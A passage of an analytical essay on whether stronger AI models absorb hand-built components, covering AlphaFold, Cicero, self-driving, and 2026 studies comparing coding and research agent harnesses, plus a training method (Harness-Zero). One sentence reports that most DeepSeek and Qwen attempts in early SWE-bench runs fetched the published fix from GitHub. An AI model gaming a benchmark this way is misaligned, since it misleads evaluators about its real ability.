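A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's 2020 system, predicted that shape from the sequence. Its designers built in a lot of knowledge about biology and geometry. The system first looked up related proteins in other species and aligned their sequences. Positions that tend to change together are often close to each other in the folded protein, so the alignment contains clues to the shape. The network also kept a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids. Any three amino acids form a triangle whose side lengths must be consistent, so "triangle updates" adjusted each pair's entry using the entries for the other two sides of each triangle containing that pair. A structure module then placed each amino acid as a rigid frame with adjustable angles, and training penalised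 chemically impossible results.

In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) kept the first half of this design and replaced most of the second. In *SimpleFold*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) removed nearly all of the design and used standard transformer blocks.

| Component | AlphaFold 2 | AlphaFold 3 | SimpleFold |
|---|---|---|---|
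| Alignment of related proteins | Central | Kept, with much less processing | Replaced by a protein language model |
| Table of pairs | Yes | Yes, largely unchanged | No |
| Frames and angles | Yes | No | No |
| Penalties for impossible chemistry | Yes | No | No |
| Predicted structures as training data | Its own | Also those of AlphaFold-Multimer | Nearly all of the training data |

AlphaFold 3 uses a diffusion model, which starts from random atom positions and improves them step by step. Learning to correct small errors teaches it local chemistry, so it no longer needs the penalties. Abramson and colleagues made the change because they had found that simplifying AlphaFold 2's structure module reduced its accuracy only modestly, and because they wanted the new system to handle DNA, RNA and small molecules, which was complicated with a scheme built around amino acids. The second reason is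 close to Sutton's claim that built-in knowledge eventually gets in the way of a more general method. AlphaFold 3 was more accurate on single proteins and on protein complexes than the last version of AlphaFold-Multimer, a variant of AlphaFold 2 for complexes.

But AlphaFold 3's diffusion model introduced a new problem, because it produced plausible structure in parts of a protein that have none. Abramson and colleagues fixed this by adding predictions from the older AlphaFold-Multimer to the training data, where such regions appear as long loose loops. For antibodies, they ranked the results of 1,000 random starts instead of the usual five. AlphaFold 3 also still depends on alignments, since it is less accurate for proteins with few known relatives. On RNA, it did not match the best entry in a 2022 contest, which human experts had helped produce.

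SimpleFold removes more of the hand-built parts and is less accurate than AlphaFold 2, especially on harder proteins. The TM-score measures how well the overall predicted shape matches the real one, with 1 for a perfect match. On a set of 183 proteins called CAMEO22, SimpleFold averaged 0.837, 3% below AlphaFold 2's 0.863. On 70 harder proteins from the CASP14 contest, it averaged 0.720, 15% below AlphaFold 2's 0.845. Growing SimpleFold from 100 million to 3 billion parameters raised its CASP14 score from 0.611 to 0.720, a larger gain than on CAMEO22, although the largest model also had more training data.

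SimpleFold also depends more on the older systems than its design suggests. Wang and colleagues trained the largest version on about 160,000 experimental structures and nearly nine million predicted by AlphaFold and another model, ESMFold. Through AlphaFold's predictions, SimpleFold probably learned some of the information that AlphaFold drew from alignments. The protein language model, trained on many sequences, presumably supplies more of that information.

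### Diplomacy and driving

In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once. Cicero, which Meta published in 2022, played the game at a human level in an online league. A planning module predicted what the other players would do and chose Cicero's moves. A language model wrote messages to fit the plan, and a set of filters removed messages that made no sense, contradicted the plan or would have harmed Cicero's position.

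Later language-model players do without most of Cicero's hand-built parts, but nobody has shown that they can do what Cicero did. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built a harness in which ordinary language models play the full game, including negotiation, with no special training. The harness has no planner or filters, but Duffy and colleagues had to refine the written description of the board repeatedly before a model with 24 billion parameters could reliably finish a match, which is a much lower standard than Cicero's. *DipLLM* (2025) describes a language model fine-tuned to choose moves in the version of Diplomacy without negotiation. Most of the tests switched off Cicero's search to save time, so they compare the two networks and don't show whether a network can manage without the search.

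Self-driving cars traditionally use a chain of separate modules to locate the car, detect other road users, predict their movements and plan a route between them. An end-to-end system instead uses one network trained to turn sensor data into driving decisions. According to *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026), modular designs still dominated the cars companies had deployed as of January 2026. Designs that keep recognisable modules but train them together were beginning to appear in industry.

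Research systems called end-to-end usually keep some of the old structure. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) places three of them, TransFuser, UniAD and LAV, close to hybrids because their training includes module-like tasks, such as intermediate goals for perception. KataGo's ownership targets work in a similar way. The human division of the problem has moved from the finished system's structure into its training. A fourth system, Roach, has no modules, but it learned in a simulator that gave it an exact overhead view of the traffic. The simulator took the place of a perception module, which in a real car would have to build that view from sensor data.

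Modules also have advantages that have little to do with how well the car drives. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) lists easier debugging, targeted improvements and the ability to replace one part at a time. A company that has to explain a crash may prefer modules even if a single network drives slightly better. The continued use of modules in deployed cars is therefore weak evidence that end-to-end networks cannot do the same work.

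### The fates side by side

The table uses the five fates defined earlier and includes the Go and olympiad systems.

| Lineage | Component | Effect on performance | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero | Human games, tactical features, rollouts | Stronger without them | Trained in |
| AlphaZero to MuZero | Rules inside the search | About equal without them | Trained in |
| AlphaGo to MuZero | Tree search in play | Much weaker without it in Go | Kept |
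| AlphaGo Zero to KataGo | Tactical features | Faster learning with them | Removed, later brought back |
| Olympiad systems | Human translation into Lean | Higher score without it | Outgrown |
| Olympiad to research mathematics | Lean's check on proofs | Unnecessary for the contest, valuable for long proofs | Kept for research |
| Stockfish | Hand-written evaluation | About 90 Elo gained by replacing it | Trained in |
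| Stockfish | Hand-specified threats | About 14 Elo gained in one test by adding them | Brought back as inputs |
| Stockfish | Hand-tuned search | Still improving | Kept |
| Stockfish to searchless chess | Search in play | 412 Elo below the teacher | Partly trained in |
| AlphaFold 2 to 3 | Frames, angles and penalties | More accurate overall | Trained in |
| AlphaFold 2 to 3 | Alignments | Less accurate where relatives are few | Kept, but reduced |
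| AlphaFold 2 to SimpleFold | Alignments and table of pairs | 3% to 15% lower scores | Partly trained in |
| Cicero to later players | Planner and message filters | No like-for-like comparison | Unclear |
| Driving systems | Separate modules | No like-for-like comparison | Mostly kept in deployed cars |

Dividing the number of absorbed components by the number of rows would not give a reliable rate of absorption. Each lineage is here because somebody found it interesting, and the number of rows depends on how finely one divides a system. AlphaGo's tactical features appear twice, once as trained in and once as brought back, because DeepMind and Wu had different amounts of hardware and different aims. The rate also depends on the date. In 2024, when Stockfish had just dropped its last hand-written formulas, its chess knowledge would have looked fully absorbed, but less than two years later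 its developers were specifying threats by hand again.

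## Controlled comparisons of whether a harness helps stronger models less

Language models allow a cleaner test of absorption than the AlphaGo programs did, because anyone can put a new model into an old harness. Researchers run several models through the same two harnesses on the same tasks and calculate how much each model gains from the more elaborate one:

gain(model) = score in the elaborate harness − score in the minimal harness.

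Suppose an older model scores 30% in a plain loop and 42% with a planner, subagents and memory, while a newer model scores 60% and 63% in the same two setups. The gain from the added components has fallen from 12 percentage points to 3, as one would expect if the newer model can do most of what they did. If the gain had stayed at 12 points, the components would still be supplying something the newer model lacks. Several groups published comparisons of this kind in 2026, and their results conflict.

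### How much a score changes on a rerun

Language models pick their words partly at random, so the same agent can fix a bug on one attempt and fail on the next. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) used this variation as a baseline for judging differences between harnesses. They ran seven models through three harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs with tests that decide whether a repair works. mini-SWE-agent is minimal, with a single shell tool and no context management. Claude Code and OpenCode are finished products that add file tools, long instructions and automatic compaction. To measure the variation, Liu and Han also reran every model in at least one harness with nothing changed. They blocked internet access because 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts in early runs had fetched the published fix from GitHub.

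On the 45 hardest tasks, two runs of the same model in the same harness typically disagreed on 13% of the outcomes. Changing only the harness left the disagreement at 13%, while changing only the model raised it to 26%.

No harness was best overall. Each of the three scored highest with two models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied with the seventh model. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model, passed 36, 37 and 36 tasks in three runs with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode. The weakest, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, did best with mini-SWE-agent, the minimal harness, passing 15 and 13 tasks, compared with 10 or 11 with Claude Code and OpenCode. These results give no evidence that weaker models depend more on an elaborate harness, at least when the minimal one has a shell.

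Rerun noise also limits what such studies can detect. If two identical runs give different results on a share f of N tasks, and each difference is equally likely to favour either run, their scores will typically differ by about √(f/N). Testing for absorption means comparing the gains of two models, which takes four runs and raises the typical difference to about √(2f/N). The table applies these formulas with f = 13%.

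| Tasks | Outcomes that change on a rerun | Typical chance difference between two runs | Typical chance difference between two gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 6 | 5.4 points | 7.6 points |
| 300 | 39 | 2.1 points | 2.9 points |
| 445 | 58 | 1.7 points | 2.4 points |

A study has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference that is about 2.8 times as large as the typical difference due to chance. With 445 tasks, a difference between two harnesses must therefore be about 5 points, which agrees with Liu and Han's calculation, and a change in a harness's gain from one model to the next must be about 7 points. If a harness helped an old model by 5 points and a new one not at all, the same study would have only about an even chance of detecting the change. With 45 tasks, according to Liu and Han, a study would detect even a 13-point difference between harnesses only about half the time.

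On a larger set of 445 easier tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores in the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other on the first run. On the second run, mini-SWE-agent fell 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant difference that would have looked like a harness effect if this had been the only run. Over both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and not significant.

The larger set was still big enough to rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of the twelve pairwise harness comparisons, which covered four models. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average. A separate study of 35 releases of one harness also found no significant gain when the model was held fixed.

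There were two notable exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other harnesses. The likely cause is a limit on response length. When a response hit the limit, Claude Code asked the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. 34 of OpenCode's attempts ended this way, and 33 of them failed. After the limit was raised on the affected tasks, OpenCode's passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, though chance could explain the improvement. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hardest tasks, OpenCode passed 27 tasks in each of two runs, while mini-SWE-agent passed 21 and 20, a gap of 14 points. On the larger set, the gap between them was less than 2 points.

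Harnesses differed more reliably in cost. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, without a detectable increase in passes. Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions at every step, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent. A component that no longer improves results can still cost money, which gives developers a reason to find and remove it.

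### Repairing bugs and writing whole programs

Hu and colleagues tested whether a harness helps stronger models less, using five Qwen and five DeepSeek models ranked from weaker to stronger. They ran each model in mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, with reasoning switched off. On 300 bugs from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified, OpenCode's advantage shrank gradually as the Qwen models got stronger. They also compared SWE-bench Verified leaderboard results from other teams, which had run successive Claude models in several harnesses.

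| Benchmark | Elaborate harness | Older model and its gain | Newer model and its gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenHands | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 13.60 points | Claude 4 Sonnet, 5.47 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | SWE-agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 9.60 points | Claude 4 Sonnet, 4.07 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | OpenCode | Qwen3-Max, 6.00 points | Qwen3.7-Max, 2.67 points |

OpenHands' gain on the leaderboard shrank only partly because the newer model left fewer failures to fix. In the minimal harness, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 52.8% of the bugs and Claude 4 Sonnet solved 64.9%. As a share of the bugs each model left unsolved, the gain still fell from 29% to 16%.

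The Qwen figures are weaker evidence than their smooth decline suggests. Gains of 6.00 and 2.67 points on 300 tasks mean 18 and 8 more bugs fixed. If reruns vary as much as they did for Liu and Han, two gains measured on 300 tasks will typically differ by 2.9 points by chance, and the observed difference was 3.3. Hu and colleagues used the least random setting for every model, but Liu and Han cite tests in which scores still varied noticeably at that setting. However, the gains shrank gradually over five models and the leaderboard results are similar, so chance is a less likely explanation than it would be for one pair of models.

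The pattern was different for the DeepSeek models. OpenCode hardly helped the oldest, DeepSeek-R1. It helped intermediate models more, but made little difference for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored 34.3% in OpenCode and 33.7% in the minimal harness. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model must reach a certain level before it can use a complicated harness, and that a much stronger model can manage without one. A researcher who tested only the first half of such a series would conclude that harnesses become more important as models improve.

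On larger tasks the trend reversed. In ProgramBench, an agent gets a working program to run and must write one from scratch that behaves the same way, which can take tens of thousands of lines of code. On a sample of 70 tasks, only the newest models consistently did better in OpenCode. On the full set of 200, Qwen3.7-Max gained 8.80 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained 7.34, compared with only 2.67 and 0.6 on bug repair. Results were similar on GitTaskBench, a set of 54 practical tasks in which an agent must use existing code. Only fairly strong models benefited from OpenCode on those tasks.

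To see which parts helped on ProgramBench, Hu and colleagues added components to mini-SWE-agent one at a time.

| Added component | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Subagents designed for ProgramBench | +5.91 | +4.46 |
| Tools for reading, writing and finding files | +4.57 | +3.54 |
| Context compression | −4.86 | −3.85 |
| All components together | +7.37 | +6.21 |

The most useful component also contained the most human knowledge of the task. Its subagents studied the original program's behaviour, compared its output with the new program's, and reviewed the result before submission. They mainly corrected how the agent investigated the original. When copying the data-processing tool jq, an agent in the minimal harness ran the original 133 times without covering its main functions, and its copy passed 25% of the tests. In the full harness, it ran the original 43 times and its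 copy passed 68%. When copying the calendar program calcurse, the agent ran the original too few times in the minimal harness, only 3 compared with 45 in the full harness, where the pass rate rose from 62% to 75%.

How much file tools help depends on the task. When Liu and Han removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code, Claude Opus 5's score on the 45 hardest bugs changed by at most one task. Fixing a bug often means changing a few lines, which a model can easily do through a shell, while writing a whole program means creating and revising many files. A longer task also gives an agent more chances to make mistakes, as in the earlier calculation about a checker.

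Hu and colleagues offer another explanation for the contrast. Bug repair has been a popular benchmark task for years, so developers may have trained newer models specifically for it. Those models would then have learned the harness's way of working for bug repair, but not yet for writing whole programs. If so, the gain on ProgramBench should shrink once developers train for that kind of task too. The experiment may have inflated that gain, because it did not let the models reason before acting and gave each only 300 steps instead of the benchmark's usual 1,000. The lower limit penalises an agent that wastes steps on unhelpful tests.

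### A working environment and the machinery around it

Brilliantov and colleagues studied machine-learning engineering, where developers had built especially elaborate harnesses. They used 30 competitions from MLE-bench, which takes past contests from the website Kaggle and awards medals according to how an agent's predictions would have ranked against people's. In each comparison, every system had the same hardware, model and time limit, usually 24 hours.

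The largest gain came from letting the model work directly on the computer. The researchers compared two versions, each with a six-hour limit. In the chat version, the model received a description of the data and replied with a complete script, which the harness ran, sending back any error message. In the other version, the model could open files, run code and correct its work as it went. GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, the two strongest models in this test, improved greatly with direct access. Gemma 4, a smaller Google model with 31 billion parameters, also improved greatly, but by less.

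The final versions of DeepSeek's V4 models gained more from the working environment than the preview versions of the same models did, which Brilliantov and colleagues take as a sign that skill with tools matters more than size. The comparison should be cleaner for the Pro model than for the smaller Flash model. The list of model files labels the build with a date in its name as the final release for Pro but as the preview for Flash, so one pair of labels may be swapped.

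This component therefore helped more as models improved, presumably because a model that makes better requests gets more out of the program that carries them out. The results were quite different for components that gave the model instructions for organising its work.

Brilliantov and colleagues tried four ways of searching through candidate solutions, such as always improving the best one so far or starting afresh each time. None was significantly better than the others. They then removed the search and let a single agent, Malena, work for the full 24 hours without a prescribed method. With GLM 5.2, Malena's medal rate was 7 to 12 percentage points higher than with the four search methods. Splitting the work among agents did not help either. On 14 of the harder competitions, a single agent won medals in 55.7% of runs, compared with 33.3% for three agents that sent one another messages.

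The same pattern appeared when Malena was compared with four published harnesses built for this kind of work. With GLM 5.2, Malena won medals in 62.5% of runs, and the best of the other harnesses won them in 47.1%. None of the four did significantly better than Malena with any of the stronger models. NatureBench consists of 40 tasks that give an agent eight hours to beat published results from Nature journals. On this benchmark, one of the other harnesses performed about as well as Malena when both used Kimi K3, succeeding on 27.1% of tasks compared with Malena's 26.7%.

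The result changed with Gemma 4. MLEvolve, a harness that keeps a tree of candidate programs and runs them itself, ranked significantly higher against the human competitors than Malena did, though the two had statistically similar medal rates. This fits the expectation that weaker models need more direction, but it is a single result from one weaker model. Gemma 4 also had a shorter context window, which may have made a 24-hour session harder.

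Malena's traces suggest that the stronger models had taken over some of the harness's work. The agent proposed unusual techniques throughout a run, but later in the run it concentrated more on combining and refining its best solutions. The MLEvolve harness makes a similar shift by design. Malena also reused its own code and checkpoints, whereas a tree search starts many separate attempts.

Malena did have some tools. One reported the remaining time and the state of the hardware, and others let it run several jobs at once. Removing all of these tools lowered its medal rate from 59.4% to 50.6%. Removing only the job tools had no such effect, so the drop probably came from losing the time and hardware report, which, like web access, supplies fresh information. As with long chains of thought, the model replaced the engineering, but users still paid for the computation. Malena cost more to run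 than some rivals, about $12 in model charges per run compared with $2 for AiScientist, because it reread its whole history at every step.

Malena was the researchers' own system, so they may have tuned it more carefully than the other harnesses. They tried to limit this advantage by fixing faults in the other harnesses and testing alternative settings. Models may also have seen solutions to old Kaggle contests during training, which is one reason the researchers also tested on NatureBench.

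A smaller comparison points the same way. *Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 82 tasks of the kind a research intern might do. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 68.3% (56 tasks) in mini-SWE-agent, 64.6% (53) in Hermes Agent and 62.2% (51) in Claude Code. These results are close enough that a rerun could change the order. Two of the other models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.7, did best in Hermes Agent.

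### A failed prediction about stronger models

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) preregistered the prediction that the strongest models would depend less on their harness. Starace ran five models in three harnesses on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning through several steps. Each model had three attempts per question in each harness. One harness was a plain loop in which the model alternated between thinking and acting. Another had the model write a plan before it could use any tools. The most elaborate divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress.

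For each model, Starace subtracted the lowest of the three scores from the highest. On the 53 easier questions, the gap was 23 points for the smallest Claude model, Haiku 4.5, but 13 for Claude Opus 4.7, 6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 4 for GPT-5.5. Starace had predicted roughly this pattern. But on the 86 harder questions, the gap for Opus reached 28 points, and the plain loop scored lowest. Opus gained more from structure than either of the smaller Claude models.

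The 28-point figure excludes attempts that failed because of a fault in the software connecting the models to the harnesses. With those attempts counted as wrong, the gap for Opus was 14 points, below Haiku's 20 and Gemini's 17. About a fifth of Opus's attempts in the two structured harnesses never finished, almost all because of this fault. Counting them as wrong is unfair to those harnesses, but excluding them could favour the harnesses if the fault occurred more often on long, difficult questions. The conclusion that the strongest Claude model gained most therefore depends on whether these attempts are excluded.

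The harnesses also had different tools. Starace had planned to give all three the same set, but the plain loop kept a web browser while the two structured harnesses had web search and a text editor. Some of the gap may have come from easier searching, which would be closer to the environment effect that Brilliantov and colleagues measured than to an effect of planning.

Starace also switched off reasoning for every model to control costs. This put the models on equal terms but excluded the ability that Brown expected to replace such harnesses. A check by Liu and Han suggests that excluding reasoning can affect the results. When they switched it off in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model's score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose by 2.2 in Claude Code and 3.4 in OpenCode. An elaborate harness may provide some of the structure that a model would otherwise produce by reasoning. However, the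 check used only 45 tasks, so the 11-point drop represents only 5 bugs.

Even with these problems, the results are evidence against the rule that a stronger model always gains less. The company that made the model seemed to matter more than the model's rank. On the harder questions, the planner, actor and rater did better than the plain loop with the Claude models, but not with Gemini or GPT-5.5. A harness may suit how one company's models behave, and a comparison across companies can then show a trend that has little to do with capability.

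### Ceilings and floors

A model that already solves 95% of a benchmark can gain at most 5 points from any harness. This ceiling makes gains appear to shrink as models improve, whether or not the models have absorbed any harness components. *HarnessX* reports results that show this effect. Its system analyzes failed attempts and rewrites the harness, for up to 15 rounds. The table gives each model's initial score, its largest gain in points and, in brackets, that gain as a share of its initial failures.

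| Benchmark | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, simulated household tasks | 83.6 + 11.2 (68%) | 76.9 + 20.9 (90%) | 53.0 + 44.0 (94%) |
| WebShop, online shopping | 60.0 + 16.0 (40%) | 55.0 + 18.0 (40%) | 36.0 + 13.0 (20%) |
| GAIA, research questions | 73.8 + 9.7 (37%) | 73.8 + 0.0 (0%) | 20.3 + 17.1 (21%) |
| SWE-bench Verified, bug repair | 76.4 + 10.9 (46%) | 45.5 + 18.2 (33%) | 23.6 + 18.2 (24%) |
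| τ³-Bench, customer dialogues | 89.6 + 5.4 (52%) | 76.2 + 14.5 (61%) | 93.5 + 1.1 (17%) |

Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest model, gained the most points on ALFWorld and GAIA and tied for the largest gain on SWE-bench Verified. It gained the least on WebShop, and it had almost no room to improve on τ³-Bench. However, the new harness removed a larger share of Sonnet's failures on SWE-bench Verified (46%) than of Qwen's (24%). The same data can therefore support opposite trends, depending on whether gains are measured in points or as a share of failures removed. Neither measure is clearly right, because the last few failures on a benchmark may be much harder to fix than the first, or may come from faulty tests.

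These gains should also be discounted somewhat, because they are the best scores from many rounds on the same tasks that guided the rewriting. By the last round, GPT-5.4's score on GAIA had fallen to 49.5%, far below where it began. The initial harnesses already had prompts and tools designed for each benchmark, so the gains measure how much a harness could still improve rather than how much each model needed one.

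A floor effect can make gains appear to grow as models become able to do the task, because a model too weak to make progress in any harness will show a gain near zero. This may explain part of the result on ProgramBench. A ceiling effect cannot explain why DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained so little on bug repair, since the model solved only about a third of those tasks in either harness.

Wang and Huang compared Mingbird, a harness they had built for small models, with four others, running models of four sizes on 18 tasks scored from 0 to 1. They found that their results could show a rise, a fall or a peak across the model sizes.

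| Model size, billions of parameters | Best minus worst of all five harnesses | Mingbird minus goose | Mingbird minus its best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.653 | 0.523 | 0.461 |
| 1.9 | 0.601 | 0.246 | 0.246 |
| 3.7 | 0.791 | 0.482 | −0.061 |
| 4.7 | 0.782 | 0.262 | 0.071 |

The gap between the best and worst harnesses seems to grow with model size. The worst was usually mini-SWE-agent, which requires a command in a particular format in every reply. Small models kept breaking this rule, so its score stayed near the minimum while the other harnesses' scores rose. Mingbird's lead over its best rival seems to shrink, mostly because one rival, pi, improved rapidly as the models grew. Its lead over goose, a fixed point of comparison, was also limited because both harnesses had perfect scores on 6 of the 15 tasks at 4.7 billion parameters. On the other nine tasks, Mingbird's lead was 0.436,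 compared with 0.262 across all 15. The apparent peak at 3.7 billion parameters comes from a model of a different family, IBM's Granite, which did especially badly in some harnesses.

Wang and Huang concluded that they could not say whether a harness matters more or less as models grow. They think a valid test needs harnesses that do not fail at every size and tasks that are difficult even for the largest model. It also needs either two model families at every size or a trend measured within one family. None of the other comparisons fully meets these conditions.

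Their records do include a clear example of a component that helped only very weak models. In the pi harness, the smallest model requested a directory listing 274 times, almost always with the same faulty command, until the error messages filled its context window. Mingbird blocks repeated calls, and turning off one of its rules against repetition lowered the smallest model's average score by 0.411. Scores at this size changed almost as much on a rerun, but on eight of the 18 tasks the model produced a required file only with the rule on, and there was no task where it did so only with the rule off. With a 4.7-billion-parameter model, pi never finished a task without producing at least one required file, even though it had no such rule.

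### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts as the minimal harness. The table lists the main comparisons and the simplest alternative in each.

| Study | Tasks | Plainest alternative | Reasoning | Gain for the strongest models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brilliantov and colleagues | Machine-learning contests | Text only, no direct access to a computer | On | Very large |
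| Brilliantov and colleagues | Machine-learning contests | One agent with a shell and files | On | None |
| Liu and Han | Bug repair | Agent with a shell | On | Mostly too small to detect |
| Hu and colleagues | Bug repair | Agent with a shell | Off | 0.6 to 2.7 points |
| Hu and colleagues | Writing whole programs | Agent with a shell | Off | 7 to 9 points |
| Starace | Research questions | Agent with a shell and browser | Off | 4 to 28 points |

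Giving a model access to a computer helps a great deal, and it helped the stronger models more. Once a model has that access, adding planning, search and teamwork usually helps little on familiar tasks. A study that compares a full agent with a chatbot will therefore find that the harness has a large effect, while one that compares two full agents may find almost none, and both results can be correct for the same model.

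The type of task explains some of the remaining differences, though length alone does not. The plain agent still did best in machine-learning contests, which take 24 hours. In those contests, an agent can hold back some of the data and use it to check whether a change has helped. On ProgramBench, it has to decide which behaviours of the original program to test, and the useful subagents were those that guided this choice. A harness may stay useful longest on tasks where the model cannot easily tell how well it is doing.

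The studies also differ in their use of reasoning. The two that found large gains for strong models, Starace's and the ProgramBench comparison, both ran with reasoning off. Brilliantov and colleagues used the highest available reasoning setting in nearly all their tests and found no benefit from extra harness components. The tasks differed too, so this doesn't prove that reasoning was the cause. Repeating the ProgramBench comparison with reasoning on would test this directly. If OpenCode's advantage disappeared, its components had been making up for the disabled reasoning. If the advantage remained, the harness would be providing something that today's strongest models lack even with reasoning on.

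### Larger models and newer models

A stronger model may be larger, newer or both, and these comparisons often don't separate the two effects. Absorption concerns what later models do, so the most relevant evidence comes from successive versions of similar models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet are close to such a pair, as are Qwen3-Max and Qwen3.7-Max. In both pairs, the leaderboard gain from the harness on bug repair shrank by more than half. The preview and final versions of DeepSeek V4 are an even closer match, but they differ in how well they use a working environment, and their gain from the harness grew.

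Wang and Huang's three Qwen models differ mainly in size, so comparing them is a better test of Gai and colleagues' prediction that a large enough model can do without the harness. The comparison reveals less about how the harness's value changes over time. Among Starace's Claude models, Opus 4.7 is both newer and more capable than Sonnet 4.6 or Haiku 4.5. Gemma 4 and GLM 5.2 differ in size, developer and probably the amount of training with tools.

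The distinction affects any estimate of the absorption lag. If a component becomes unnecessary because models get larger, the lag depends on when developers can afford to train and run a larger model. If it becomes unnecessary because of training, a company could shorten the lag by training models on the right tasks, and a newer model of the same size might no longer need the component. The narrowing on bug repair fits both explanations, since newer models have probably both become more capable in general and had more practice at that kind of work. Separating the two explanations requires an experiment that keeps the model's size fixed and changes only its training.

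## Training experiments that move harness behaviour into a model

The most direct evidence of absorption comes from experiments that train one model and test it before and after, with the component removed. The model's size, its earlier training and the tasks stay the same, so a clear improvement must come from the new training. In the notation used earlier, M is the original model, M* the trained one, H₀ the original harness and H* the improved one. Four scores give two useful measures:

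share recovered = [score(M*, H₀) − score(M, H₀)] / [score(M, H*) − score(M, H₀)]

remaining gain = score(M*, H*) − score(M*, H₀)

If the model has fully absorbed the improvements, the share recovered is about 100% and the remaining gain is about zero. The share can exceed 100% because training may also teach the model things that the harness never supplied. A good experiment therefore includes a control copy of the model that gets similar training without the harness's guidance. Even then, the result shows only that training can absorb a component, and developers may choose not to do that training.

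### From prompts to trained behaviour

*Prompting, Scaffolding, Post-Training*, an essay on the history of reasoning in language models, describes two well-known prompting methods from 2022 that became trained behaviour within a few years. In one of them, step-by-step prompting, people gave a model a few worked examples, or just the instruction "Let's think step by step". The model wrote down intermediate results it could use in later steps.

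Training made the instruction to reason step by step unnecessary. In an early method called STaR, a model wrote explanations for many problems, and researchers trained it on the explanations that led to correct answers. In 2024 OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without first training it on worked examples, and the model began to produce long chains of reasoning.

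ReAct, published in October 2022, prompted a model to use tools by writing a thought, then an action such as a search, and then reading the result before thinking again. Toolformer, which Meta published four months later, trained a model to decide which tool to call, when to call it, what to send and how to use the reply. Training therefore replaced the part of ReAct that explained how to use tools, but the harness still ran them.

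These histories are weaker evidence than an experiment. Comparing o1 with GPT-4o could not isolate the effect of the training that replaced the prompt, because they are two different models.

### How Harness-Zero works

In *Harness-Zero*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to behave as if it were in an elaborate harness while working in a minimal one with a single shell tool. Their method has five steps.

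1. Another model, Kimi K3, studies the tasks that Qwen failed and writes a better harness for each field of work. It adds tools, written procedures, notes on common mistakes and automatic checks, and revises them over three rounds. People did not design these particular components, but engineers write the same kinds.
2. The researchers convert this harness into private guidance for a reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol. A rule that would have blocked a risky action becomes a warning to the reviewer. A special tool becomes a description of how to do the same job with shell commands.
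3. Qwen, the student, attempts training tasks in the minimal harness. Before each step runs, the reviewer either accepts it or replaces it with a complete step that the student could have written. It may replace at most five steps per attempt.
4. The harness runs the accepted step, and the student continues from the result. The reviewer cannot see the correct answer or open the student's files, so it can obtain a missing fact only by having the student look it up.
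5. The researchers fine-tune the student on the accepted steps. They then remove the reviewer and its guidance and test the student on new tasks in the minimal harness.

For example, some spreadsheet tasks come with a few answers already filled in, and a careless agent overwrites them. If the student is about to finish without checking for this, the reviewer can replace its final message with a command that compares the new file with the original. The student sees the result and repairs any damage. On 26 test tasks, the untrained model protected these cells only with the evolved harness. The trained model protected them on 24 of those tasks without the harness.

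The process resembles AlphaGo Zero's learning from its own search, except that here the guidance comes from a separate and much stronger model.

### What the trained model could do alone

Ye and colleagues tested the models on editing spreadsheets, carrying out errands across simulated apps in AppWorld, and identifying substances that could react to form a given product. The table gives success rates in percent.

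| Model and harness | Spreadsheets | AppWorld | Chemistry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, minimal harness | 31.0 | 26.8 | 12.0 | 23.3 |
| Original model, evolved harness | 39.0 | 48.2 | 38.0 | 41.7 |
| Trained separately for each field, minimal harness | 44.0 | 58.9 | 30.0 | 44.3 |
| Trained once for all three, minimal harness | 47.0 | 39.3 | 21.0 | 35.8 |

The separately trained models recovered 114% of the harness's average gain, but their lead over the original model with its harness is small. They completed 5 more spreadsheet tasks out of 100 and 6 more AppWorld scenarios out of 56, but 8 fewer chemistry tasks out of 100. It is safer to conclude that they roughly matched the harness. A single model trained for all three fields recovered about two-thirds of the gain. This lower figure matters for general-purpose models because they have to absorb many harnesses at once.

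In chemistry, the models recovered only 69% of the gain. The spreadsheet and AppWorld harnesses mostly contained procedures, such as looking before editing and checking afterwards. The chemistry harness also contained knowledge of reactions and code for generating candidate answers. Ye and colleagues think models may need more training data or earlier training on the subject to learn these.

They also looked for 28 specific behaviours that the original model showed on some tasks only with the evolved harness. On those tasks, the trained model exhibited them 82.3% of the time on average. It always reloaded a saved workbook to check it, but when an app returned results in several pages, it fetched every page in only 21 of 53 cases.

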